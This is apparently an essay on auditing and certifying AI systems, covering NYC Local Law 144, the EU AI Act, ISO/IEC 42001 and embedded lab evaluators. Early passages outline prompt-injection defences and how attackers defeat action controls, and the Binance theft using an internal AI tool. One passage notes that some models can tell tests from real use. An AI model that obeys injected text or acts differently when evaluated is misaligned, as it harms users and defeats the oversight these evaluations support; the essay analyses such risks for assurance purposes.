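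*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) uses both kinds of protection. It proves that, in its design, text from an attacker cannot authorise an action or change which operation the system carries out, and no adaptive attacker managed to do either. This proof could support a guarantee about authorisation. For attacks on the model's text output, the paper reports only that 94 percent of fixed injections were blocked, which could support a forecast but not a guarantee.

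Controls on actions can still fail if an attacker forges the label that marks a document as trusted, or words an invoice so that an employee approves it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing such controls with attackers who know the rules and try both routes. It warns that researchers may be repeating the mistake they made with earlier defences, because strong adaptive attackers had not yet tested these controls. Its protocol also counts how often a system asks the user for approval, since people who must approve everything may stop reading the requests.

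### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's report on how they did it. In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who his colleagues were. In September, they offered another engineer a job at a company that didn't exist, and after several interviews gave him a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October, they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two more developers. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers.

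The FBI blames a North Korean group for the Binance hack, and North Korea denies it. The headline of Landymore's article (2026), *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, attributes the hack to employees having AI write their code. But in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considers the use of Binance's own AI tool the only new element. The other steps, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software, needed no AI.

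It isn't clear from these accounts what the attackers did with the AI tool, so it would be wrong to present the theft as a case of prompt injection. If Segal's account is correct, it's also doubtful that better tests of the AI model would have prevented the theft. Such tests don't measure how much access an engineer's credentials give, or whether engineers run strangers' code on their work laptops. Binance could have learned more from an exercise in which hired testers started with one infected laptop and tried to reach the wallets. Segal advises running unfamiliar code on a disposable virtual machine (a simulated computer that the user deletes afterwards), which works whether or not the engineer suspects anything.

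### Assumptions written into the certificate

Makers of other IT products have long had to certify security without controlling where customers use the product. Many use Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) for evaluating products such as smart cards, firewalls and operating systems. The vendor writes a security target, which identifies the exact product and version, lists the threats the product should counter, and states assumptions about the operating environment, such as a locked room and competent administrators. An approved laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a certification body issues the certificate.

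Evaluators also look for weaknesses themselves. They rate the effort an attack would take by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires, and the product has to resist attackers up to a chosen level. The certificate therefore covers attackers up to that level in a stated environment, which the buyer has to provide.

Microsoft obtained a Common Criteria certificate for Windows 2000 in 2002, at level 4 of 7. The levels describe how thoroughly evaluators examine a product, not how strong an attacker it can resist. The requirements behind the certificate assumed cooperative users and connected systems under the same management, and called for protection only against casual or accidental breaches. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* (2003), the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro objected that few customers used Windows under such conditions, since most connected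 it to the internet.

Still, a buyer who read the assumptions in Microsoft's certificate could tell that the evaluation didn't cover a computer on the open internet, whereas a bare claim that Windows was "secure" would have given no such warning. The US Government Accountability Office also reported in *Information Assurance* (2006) that evaluation had uncovered flaws, which vendors could then fix, and had improved how some vendors developed their products. However, it found that the American programme lacked measures of its effectiveness, so it was hard to show how much the evaluations improved security.

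Even a buyer who meets every assumption can be exposed, because evaluators may miss a flaw. In 2017, researchers announced that certified chips from the manufacturer Infineon had been generating weak cryptographic keys for years. Estonia had to suspend the electronic functions of about 760,000 identity cards. A certificate also applies to only one version of a product, so a customer may have to choose between keeping the certified version and installing a security patch that makes the product safer.

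An assessor could write a similar certificate for the invoice assistant. It would state the model version, the tools the assistant can use and the effort an attacker would need, and it would assume that staff register every payee and connect no other tools. Software could enforce the list of payees, but someone at the company would have to check that nobody had connected the assistant to the staff database. The certificate would be much easier to obtain if the assessor assumed that all incoming documents are trustworthy, but that would exclude prompt injection from the evaluation, and the certificate would be of little use to a company that receives invoices from strangers.

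## Whether an audit can replace evaluation in use

Few buyers can test an AI system thoroughly themselves, so many would like to rely on an auditor's report. California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits mandatory, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, though lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. How much readers can learn about harm from a report depends mainly on what the auditor examined.

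### Four objects of an audit

| What the auditor examines | Evidence | Access the auditor needs | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and management processes | Policies, risk registers, records of decisions, interviews | Files and staff | The organisation has certain procedures and follows them |
| A model's behaviour | Inputs and the outputs they produce, sometimes code | At least the ability to submit inputs | The model behaves in a certain way on inputs like those tested |
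| An integrated system | Tests of connected parts, logs, permissions, observation of operators | The vendor's and the customer's systems | The parts and people work together in the configuration examined |
| Outcomes among affected people | Records of decisions, complaints, follow-up of the people concerned | The customer's records, and often the people themselves | A harm occurred this often in the group and period studied |

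An auditor of management processes at the warehouse company would read its hiring policy and ask who approved the job-application scoring tool. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* provides materials for this kind of audit, including interview questions and a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage. It also has a rubric that covers outcomes, so one assessment can examine both processes and outcomes. The company's files could be in order while the tool wrongly rejects 800 people a year, because the policy may never have required a recruiter to look at low scores.

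To audit a model's behaviour, an auditor must be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, which is known as black-box access. Some questions require more access than this. Diakopoulos gives the example of an auditor who needs a language model's internal parameters to find out whether further training would remove its safeguards. The pymetrics auditors also had more than black-box access, since they had the company's source code.

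Audits of integrated systems look for faults in the connections between components. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) shows why such faults matter, using the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Boeing had updated and installed the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots had no training in countering the errors that followed. In the scoring tool, the upload form might cut off every CV after two pages, and an auditor who gave complete CVs directly to the model would miss this.

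To audit outcomes, the auditor could take a random sample of the people the warehouse company rejected and have experts read their applications to estimate how many were qualified. Such an audit is itself an evaluation of the deployed system.

### What an audit adds to the evidence

An audit can provide an independent review of evidence against set criteria, but its conclusions about harm can't go beyond what that evidence supports. If an auditor confirms the vendor's 10 percent error rate on stored applications, the employer still has to find out who applies and whether anyone reviews the low scores.

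An independent audit can give a buyer much better evidence that a vendor's claim is true, but only for the conditions the claim covers. Suppose one tool in five has a much higher error rate than its vendor claims. If vendors report good results for 60 percent of these tools and for all the others, a good vendor report leaves a 13 percent chance that the claim is false. If an independent auditor passes only 10 percent of the bad tools and all the others, a good audit report leaves a chance of about 2 percent. But if the claim covers applications in English, the audit doesn't show how well the tool works for the warehouse's applicants who write in a second language.

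An auditor could also use evidence about management to predict harm. For example, employers with a working complaints procedure might wrongly reject half as many people as employers without one. An auditor who found such a procedure could then forecast a lower rate of wrongful rejection, but only because earlier evaluations in use had measured that rate at many employers.

Audits may also reduce harm without measuring it. A company that expects an audit may start reviewing low scores beforehand. This is a good reason to require audits, even ones that only check paperwork, but the auditor's report would not show how many people the reviews had helped.

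### What auditors examine in practice

Davis, Martin and Moon searched for audits that go beyond the model. From 4,259 documents, they selected 58 that focused on integrating AI systems. They sorted the places where integration can fail into connections between the parts of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between several AI systems. A hospital's diagnostic tool could fail at any of these connections. Its software might garble patients' records before they reach the model, doctors might ignore its advice, or another company's language model might give it bad summaries.

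Even in this selection, technical performance was the quality assessed most often, in 69 percent of the documents. Privacy was not among the ten most common qualities. The tenth, non-discrimination, was assessed in 25.9 percent, so at most 15 of the 58 documents assessed privacy. Only four assessed oversight, meaning whether someone has clear authority over the system and exercises that authority. One of these examined how social workers changed or kept their own risk assessments after seeing a child-protection algorithm's score. A buyer would want to know much the same about recruiters using the scoring tool.

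Davis and colleagues also found documents that presented a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. One was described as an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, but it reported only measures of the model, such as its sensitivity. A reader who saw "system audit" in the title could easily think the researchers had studied how doctors used the results.

Aerospace auditors work under stricter conditions. They come from outside the company, follow an established standard and test the system as a whole for faults. Davis and colleagues selected AI documents that met the last condition, but most did not meet the other two. Nearly three quarters used an internal approach, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. Limited access explains much of this. When auditors examined the drug company AstraZeneca's development of AI, for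 example, its dependence on outside suppliers of data and models limited what they could check.

These figures describe published research, not the auditing industry. Almost two thirds of the documents propose a method instead of applying an existing one, and the search ended in November 2024. The best evidence on audits that companies bought comes from New York City.

### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. These requirements are much weaker than making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist", which is how news outlets first described the law, according to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues,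 2025).

For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied with it, although the employer may be liable under other laws. The law also doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

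*Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of the auditing firm Holistic AI, shows that the median can hide bias. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but 30 of the men and only 10 of the women score above 80. The official impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only those scoring above 80, the ratio for interviews is 0.33. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which can also miss differences at the top.

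The law is better than an ordinary laboratory test in one respect, because its rules call for historical data, meaning records from the tool's use on real applicants (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An audit of one employer's own records would therefore be a limited evaluation in use. But the paper adds that the rules do not specify whether the auditor should examine the tool alone or the whole decision, including what recruiters do with the scores.

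The records may also come from other employers. An employer can rely on an audit of pooled records if it contributed its own or has never used the tool before.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large employer | 2,400 of 4,000 | 2,280 of 4,000 | 0.95 |
| Small employer | 90 of 150 | 45 of 150 | 0.50 |
| Pooled | 2,490 of 4,150 | 2,325 of 4,150 | 0.93 |

The small employer can publish a ratio of 0.93, although its own ratio is 0.50 and the difference is far too large to be due to chance. Pooling is useful because an employer with 12 applicants a year could never calculate a meaningful ratio from its own data. The law could have allowed pooling only for such employers, or required auditors to publish each large contributor's figures separately.

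Gerchick and colleagues collected every bias audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in all. They found that auditors often did not make clear how they had combined the data, and that many applicants' sex or race was missing. Missing data can hide a large disparity. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90. It also selects 400 of another 1,000 applicants who did not state their sex. If that group contained 500 men, of whom 300 were selected, and 500 women, of whom 100 were selected, the true ratio is 0.69, below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues found that, after allowing for missing data, tools in the published audits could often be in violation of this rule, although this does not show that they were.

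### Missing notices and weak enforcement

Applicants have had trouble finding the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the documents that 391 employers would have to publish if the law applied to them. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. In the earlier example, the hospital could argue that a score beside an application does not replace its recruiter's judgement. The warehouse company could hardly argue this, because it rejects people automatically.

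This discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Perhaps most tools in New York would do as well, or employers that saw worse figures decided that the law did not apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called this enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the department had found one case of possible non-compliance and the Comptroller's staff found 17. According to a statement on the review,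 reprinted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. Applicants who do not know that a tool screened them are also unlikely to complain about it.

The department has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It also has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale advises companies in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement from an agency with more money and staff. More inspectors could find more missing audits, but they would not change what the audits calculate. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) may help more with what audits calculate, since it requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees.

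Some auditors already do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes an audit for Local Law 144 that also covers governance and risk assessment, because calculations alone are not enough to capture or prevent discrimination. An employer that passes such an audit has probably thought harder about its tool. But the extra evidence is mostly about management, and it does not correct an impact ratio calculated from pooled or incomplete data.

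The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a non-profit in Washington, argues in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the law's scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. It warns that badly designed assessment schemes could ignore the harms that affect people most or "do more to protect AI companies than people". CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and bring other expertise, but cautions that it is hard to build an evaluation that measures what the assessor intends and hard to foresee how people will use a system.

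Narrow audits have one advantage, which CDT (2025) pointed out. Assessing a specific harm against a defined standard is a good way to prompt action, such as making a required repair or keeping a product off the market. Local Law 144 loses most of this advantage because it defines a calculation but sets no threshold.

### Certificates based on outcomes

If audits fail because they examine the wrong evidence, a certificate could require better evidence. Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose this in a July 2026 paper for the Digital Trust Council. They compared ten existing instruments, including NIST's framework, the EU AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, and concluded that none requires evidence that a system benefits the people it is meant to serve.

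Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate with tiers, like the LEED ratings for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible developers already produce, such as safety tests and incident records, and each higher tier would require stronger evidence of outcomes. An independent body would assess deployed systems, including how people use them and what happens when something goes wrong. Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect buyers to create demand for the certificate. They cite SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect customers' data, which became nearly compulsory because business customers began asking for it.

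They also answer the objection that companies lack the necessary measurements, replying that large AI developers already have much of the evidence and mainly need to standardise it. They tell those who would prefer regulation that certificates can provide information while legislators are still at work. Connecticut has created a pilot programme in which independent organisations assess whether AI systems meet objectives set by the state. They concede that a certificate will achieve little if buyers care only about price and convenience, so they would make it part of procurement rules and insurance pricing.

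The reply about existing evidence is weaker than it looks, because developers have safety tests and monitoring logs but the warehouse company has the applications. Often nobody has recorded which rejected applicants were qualified. A lowest-tier certificate based on developers' evidence would therefore have much the same limits as the audits that Papakonstantinou and colleagues criticise, and buyers who notice only the logo might not realise it has those limits.

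A new system has no outcomes yet, so its first customers can't rely on a certificate about them. The vendor could run a pilot at the hospital and show the results to the warehouse company, but those results might not hold there. Once there are outcomes, an assessor still has to compare them with what would have happened without the tool. If the warehouse company wrongly rejects 800 people while using the tool, the tool has reduced wrongful rejections only if the company would otherwise have made more of them.

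These problems limit what the first certificate can cover, but they don't defeat the proposal. If the assessor renewed the certificate every year, each renewal could use the previous year's outcomes. The employer would then be relying on an evaluation in use, signed by an independent assessor. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that American public law on procurement and performance measurement already gives agencies the authority to demand continuing evaluation, so a government buyer need not wait for a certificate.

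### Auditing the objective

An audit can also take a system's goal for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, return to the health programme that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs. They argue that an audit which starts after an institution has chosen the objective may certify an unequal policy "with impressive technical documentation". They call this bias laundering, although they don't suggest that auditors do it on purpose. They want every audit of a consequential system to answer four questions:

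- Who defined the problem, and what alternatives did they consider?
- Who controls the data, the model and the contracts?
- Who receives the benefits, and who bears the errors?
- Who can contest a decision and get it corrected?

An auditor could answer much of this before a system goes into use. At the warehouse company, the answer to the first question might be that the vendor chose to predict who stays for a year and nobody at the company knew. An auditor can also easily investigate the last question by submitting a few test complaints and seeing whether anyone replies.

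An ordinary test against a measure of illness would have exposed the health programme's fault, so the programme is not the best support for the proposal. The proposal is more useful where a system predicts exactly what its owner wants and the aim is in dispute. For example, a benefits agency that wants to cut spending could set an equal error rate for every group and still make honest claimants spend weeks proving their innocence. Ragnedda and Ruiu would count such burdens as part of the system's performance. The auditor can report them, but whether the savings justify them is a political question that audit evidence cannot settle.

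### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In many audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor can please the client without falsifying anything, by agreeing to leave out the employer's cut-off or to test last year's version, and then reporting truthfully on what it did test. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and therefore vulnerable to financial dependence on the AI companies they assess.

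Avani Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and so stands to gain if more companies need them. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the 29 September 2026 accord between the White House and large AI companies, which calls for outside auditors or evaluators, but objects that it doesn't define who qualifies or what independence means. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Auditors of accounts and computer security have long had rules on competence and conflicts of interest, and Desai wants similar ones for AI. For example, an auditor who helped design a company's safeguards should not judge them.

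These rules are sensible and would help buyers, even though they would also help Schellman. They mostly guard against dishonest reports. Desai also wants reports to state what the assessor excluded, which matters more for harm in use, because an independent and competent auditor can still examine the wrong thing. One new service that Desai praises combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. The repeated tests should catch changes in the product, but not necessarily changes in how customers use it.

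Competence in auditing is also scarce. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, lists quality, skills and access to information among the main problems in the AI assurance market.

Other proposals would change who chooses or pays evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they would no longer depend on developers to choose them. Under another plan, the government would set safety outcomes and license competing organisations to verify them. Fathom, which campaigns for this model, criticises OpenAI's version in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* because developers would hire their own auditors and the government would set only the auditing method. Fathom prefers standards that specify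 how much harm is acceptable, which a fixed method does not do.

Licensing may not be enough if developers can still choose the most lenient licensed organisation. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk, while an auditor may lose only some reputation. The insurer would also have a reason to keep monitoring the system after it is sold. But it would care about harms that lead to successful claims, and a qualified order picker who never learns why the software rejected her will not file a claim.

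### Evaluators inside AI companies

An auditor's independence is of little use without access to the evidence. In 2026, some of the largest AI developers began to give outside evaluators continuing access instead of a few weeks with a model before its release. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit evaluator METR would have access similar to employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator works within an agreed scope and can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

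The strongest reason to give evaluators deeper access is that some models can tell a test from real use. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models and would benefit from such access, therefore wants evaluators to examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. An evaluator inside the company might also compare the model's behavior in tests with records of what it did for the company's engineers. That comparison would be an evaluation in use, and an outsider with only black-box access could not make it.

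Access alone does not produce this evidence, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Evaluators still have to choose a question, collect suitable records and publish enough for others to judge the answer. An agreed scope can leave out the most important question, and a redaction can remove the example that would have convinced a reader. Evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. METR states that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens, the units used to measure model use, for its research. A company that can withdraw these has some influence over the evaluator even if it pays no fee.

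The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a body that AI companies set up, says that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. The companies have an interest in keeping control, but the point is fair because their own staff know the systems best and are there when something changes at night.

Embedded evaluators can learn a great deal about how a developer uses its own models, but much less about how customers use them. If the scoring tool runs on OpenAI's model, an assessor at OpenAI might discover that the model treats some names differently, but the warehouse company holds the records of its cut-off and rejected applications. Diakopoulos notes that an auditor may need access to several organisations for this reason. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI do not bind their customers, so an auditor who wants to know what happened to the order pickers has to ask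 their employer.

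## What certificates settle in law

A certificate has whatever legal effect a statute or court gives it. A statute can forbid selling a product without a certificate, make authorities presume that a certified product meets certain requirements, or give the maker a defence in court. If no statute does any of this, the certificate is one piece of evidence among others.

Two American cases on medical devices show how much the legal effect of a regulator's review can vary. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a man sued under state law after a catheter burst in his artery. The Supreme Court barred his claims because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter its full approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a suit over a pacemaker proceed because the FDA had only found the pacemaker equivalent to an older device. The agency spent an average of about 1,200 hours on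 a full review and 20 on a finding of equivalence. Neither Europe nor the United States gives AI hiring tools the kind of protection the catheter had.

### A hiring tool under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses. Vendors can sometimes declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if the system profiles people. A vendor selling the job-application scoring tool in Europe therefore could not make this declaration, because scoring applicants from their CVs is profiling.

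Article 9 requires the vendor to manage risk throughout the tool's life. The vendor has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when employers use the tool as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. It also has to test the tool against metrics and thresholds it chose beforehand. The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so the vendor sets one and justifies it. But the vendor can't ignore the warehouse company's automatic cut-off just because it tests the tool in a laboratory, since any vendor could foresee that some customers will reject low scorers automatically.

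Under Article 10, the vendor's data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and suited to the setting in which employers will use the tool. The vendor must also look for and correct biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. If it markets the tool to employers whose applicants often write in a second language, it would find it hard to defend a test set written only by native speakers.

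Checking for bias often requires data on ethnicity or health, which European law protects strictly. Vendors of high-risk systems already had permission to use such data, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extends that permission to the organisations that deploy these systems, on the grounds that bias can also result from what deployers do. The warehouse company may therefore analyse its applicants' ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, provided that it protects the data and deletes them afterwards, but the provision doesn't oblige it to check for bias.

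Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the instructions for use, the vendor must declare the tool's accuracy and describe foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The tool must also resist outsiders who try to change its output, for example by hiding instructions in a CV.

The vendor then carries out the conformity assessment itself. Under Article 43, it checks its own quality management and technical documents against the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require an outside assessor. A hiring tool can therefore reach the European market certified only by its maker. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) counts this among the main gaps in the law. The vendor still risks a large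 fine, but only if an authority later examines the tool and finds that it breaks the rules.

A tool needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the vendor did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the tool's compliance or purpose. An employer could probably use the vendor's own settings to raise its cut-off from 50 to 65 without a new assessment, even though that change lowered the impact ratio from 0.82 to 0.51 in the earlier example of two groups with different average scores.

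### What the employer has to assess

Article 27 adds an assessment based on the context of use. Before first using a high-risk system, certain deployers must describe how and how often they will use it, whom it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. They must also report the results to the market surveillance authority.

But the duty covers only public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. If the hospital is public, it has to assess the scoring tool. The bank would have to assess a credit-scoring system, but not this one. The warehouse company has no duty to assess its tool, although it wrongly rejects 800 people a year and the hospital wrongly rejects only three. Under the 2026 amendments, deployers can refer to an assessment they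 already made under data protection law, and the EU's AI Office will write a questionnaire to make the work easier. Neither change extends the duty to more employers.

The warehouse company has obligations too. It must follow the vendor's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works. European data protection law also restricts decisions that software makes alone when they significantly affect someone, so the automatic cut-off could be illegal whatever the vendor's declaration covers.

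Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance after the sale, for as long as employers use it. Some of these data must come from the employers. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template, by 2 September 2027.

The Act does not treat conformity as proof that a system is harmless. Under Article 82, an authority that finds a risk to people's rights in a fully compliant system must still require the company to deal with it. The EU's new product liability directive applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It has courts presume that a product was defective if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred, but it creates no presumption that a product was safe because it followed every rule. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone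 whose only complaint is discrimination has to use other laws.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

Duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for hiring and the other uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
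| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a type and model, so it also covers copies sold later. If the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the scoring tool in November 2027, the warehouse company could buy the same model in 2029 without the high-risk duties applying. This may discourage vendors from improving old tools, since redesigning one to make it fairer could end its exemption.

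### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are broad, and vendors can use technical standards to work out what "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently representative" data means. A standard becomes a harmonised standard for the Act when the EU cites it in its Official Journal. According to the European Commission's request to the standards bodies, a high-risk system that conforms to such a standard is presumed to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees then has to show why. Vendors may prove compliance in another way, but without this presumption.

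The first harmonised standard for the Act is EN 18286, on quality management. According to Digital Policy Alert, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274 brought it into effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for any organisation that provides AI systems, in any sector. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, written when the standard was still a draft, explains that it addresses Article 17, which requires vendors to have written procedures for matters such as design, testing and data management. By following EN 18286, a vendor can show that it has a process for testing its tool for bias, but not that the tool passed.

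The draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, addresses the harm more directly. CEN and CENELEC opened it for public comment in October 2026. As Napolitano describes the draft, a vendor would have to identify groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, it would choose a measure of fairness, justify the choice and set its tolerance before testing. The vendor would record all this in a "bias profile" in the technical documents. The burden of showing that the system is acceptable would be on the vendor.

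A hiring tool can pass one measure of bias and fail another. In Napolitano's example, 100 people with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes apply for a job, and 50 of the first group and 20 of the second are qualified. A tool that finds 80 percent of the qualified people in each group recommends 40 with blue shoes and 16 with red. If it recommends nobody else, its impact ratio is 0.40, half the minimum under the American four-fifths rule. A tool that recommends 30 from each group has a ratio of 1.00, but at least 10 of the people it recommends with red shoes are unqualified, and it leaves out at least 20 qualified people with blue shoes. Under the draft, a vendor could defend either tool, so a buyer who learns only that a tool conforms to the standard won't know which kind it is. Rejected applicants would know even less, because only the vendor and the authorities would see the bias profile.

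Napolitano also reports that the draft requires tests of a system's data and output but only recommends testing its outcomes in the real world. If the final version keeps this difference and the EU cites that version, a vendor could gain a presumption of conformity on bias without any evidence of whom employers reject.

There is also a dispute about who writes these standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that the process was not open or inclusive enough, and the European Commission has had to reply to an inquiry. Outsiders have some access. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations on the committee responsible, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the network of national equality bodies.

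### What ISO/IEC 42001 certifies

Companies that want an outside certificate for their AI work often choose ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits the organisation uses to control its use of AI. A certification body checks that the management system exists and works, usually returns every year and renews the certificate after three years.

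The certificate names an organisation and a scope, such as "development of recruitment software", but does not certify the software itself. Two vendors could both hold it even if one's tool wrongly marked down 10 percent of qualified applicants and the other's 30 percent, provided each had followed its own procedure for deciding what error rate to accept. The standard requires an organisation to assess how its AI may affect people and society, but sets no limit on acceptable harm.

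ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on such assessments, including when to do one, whom to involve, and how to record a system's intended uses, foreseeable misuses, benefits and harms. The vendor could follow it to describe the warehouse company's automatic cut-off before selling the tool, so the assessment would cover part of the deployment. But the standard sets no requirements, so nobody can issue a certificate of conformity with it. The assessment is also limited by what the organisation knows about its customers.

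Neither document creates a presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act. The standards bodies wrote EN 18286 partly because ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation manage AI in light of its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect the safety and rights of the people a product affects.

### American defences tied to NIST's framework

Some American legislators have given companies legal credit for following NIST's work. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone does not prove intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and the company must first get 60 days to correct a violation.

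Under the Texas Act, a company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing such as red teaming, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also counts, but only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework for managing AI risk. Following NIST's profile is therefore not a defence by itself. The Act also presumes that every defendant took reasonable care unless the attorney general shows otherwise. Neither the defence nor the presumption protects a company against a claim under federal law.

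The Texas provision also fits NIST's documents awkwardly. NIST wrote the framework as voluntary guidance without pass marks, and its first draft warned against using it to certify systems. The profile for generative AI suggests about 200 actions, from which organisations are supposed to choose those that suit them. A Texas judge deciding whether a company "substantially complies" will therefore need a threshold that NIST never set. Because the Act refers to the latest version, the condition also changes whenever NIST revises the profile.

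Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and presumed that they had done so if they met its detailed duties. These included having a risk programme modelled on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something equally strict. The Act also gave a defence to companies that followed such a framework and found and corrected their own violations. These provisions never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the law was due to start. In May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) repealed and rewrote the part of the state's statutes that contained the Act.

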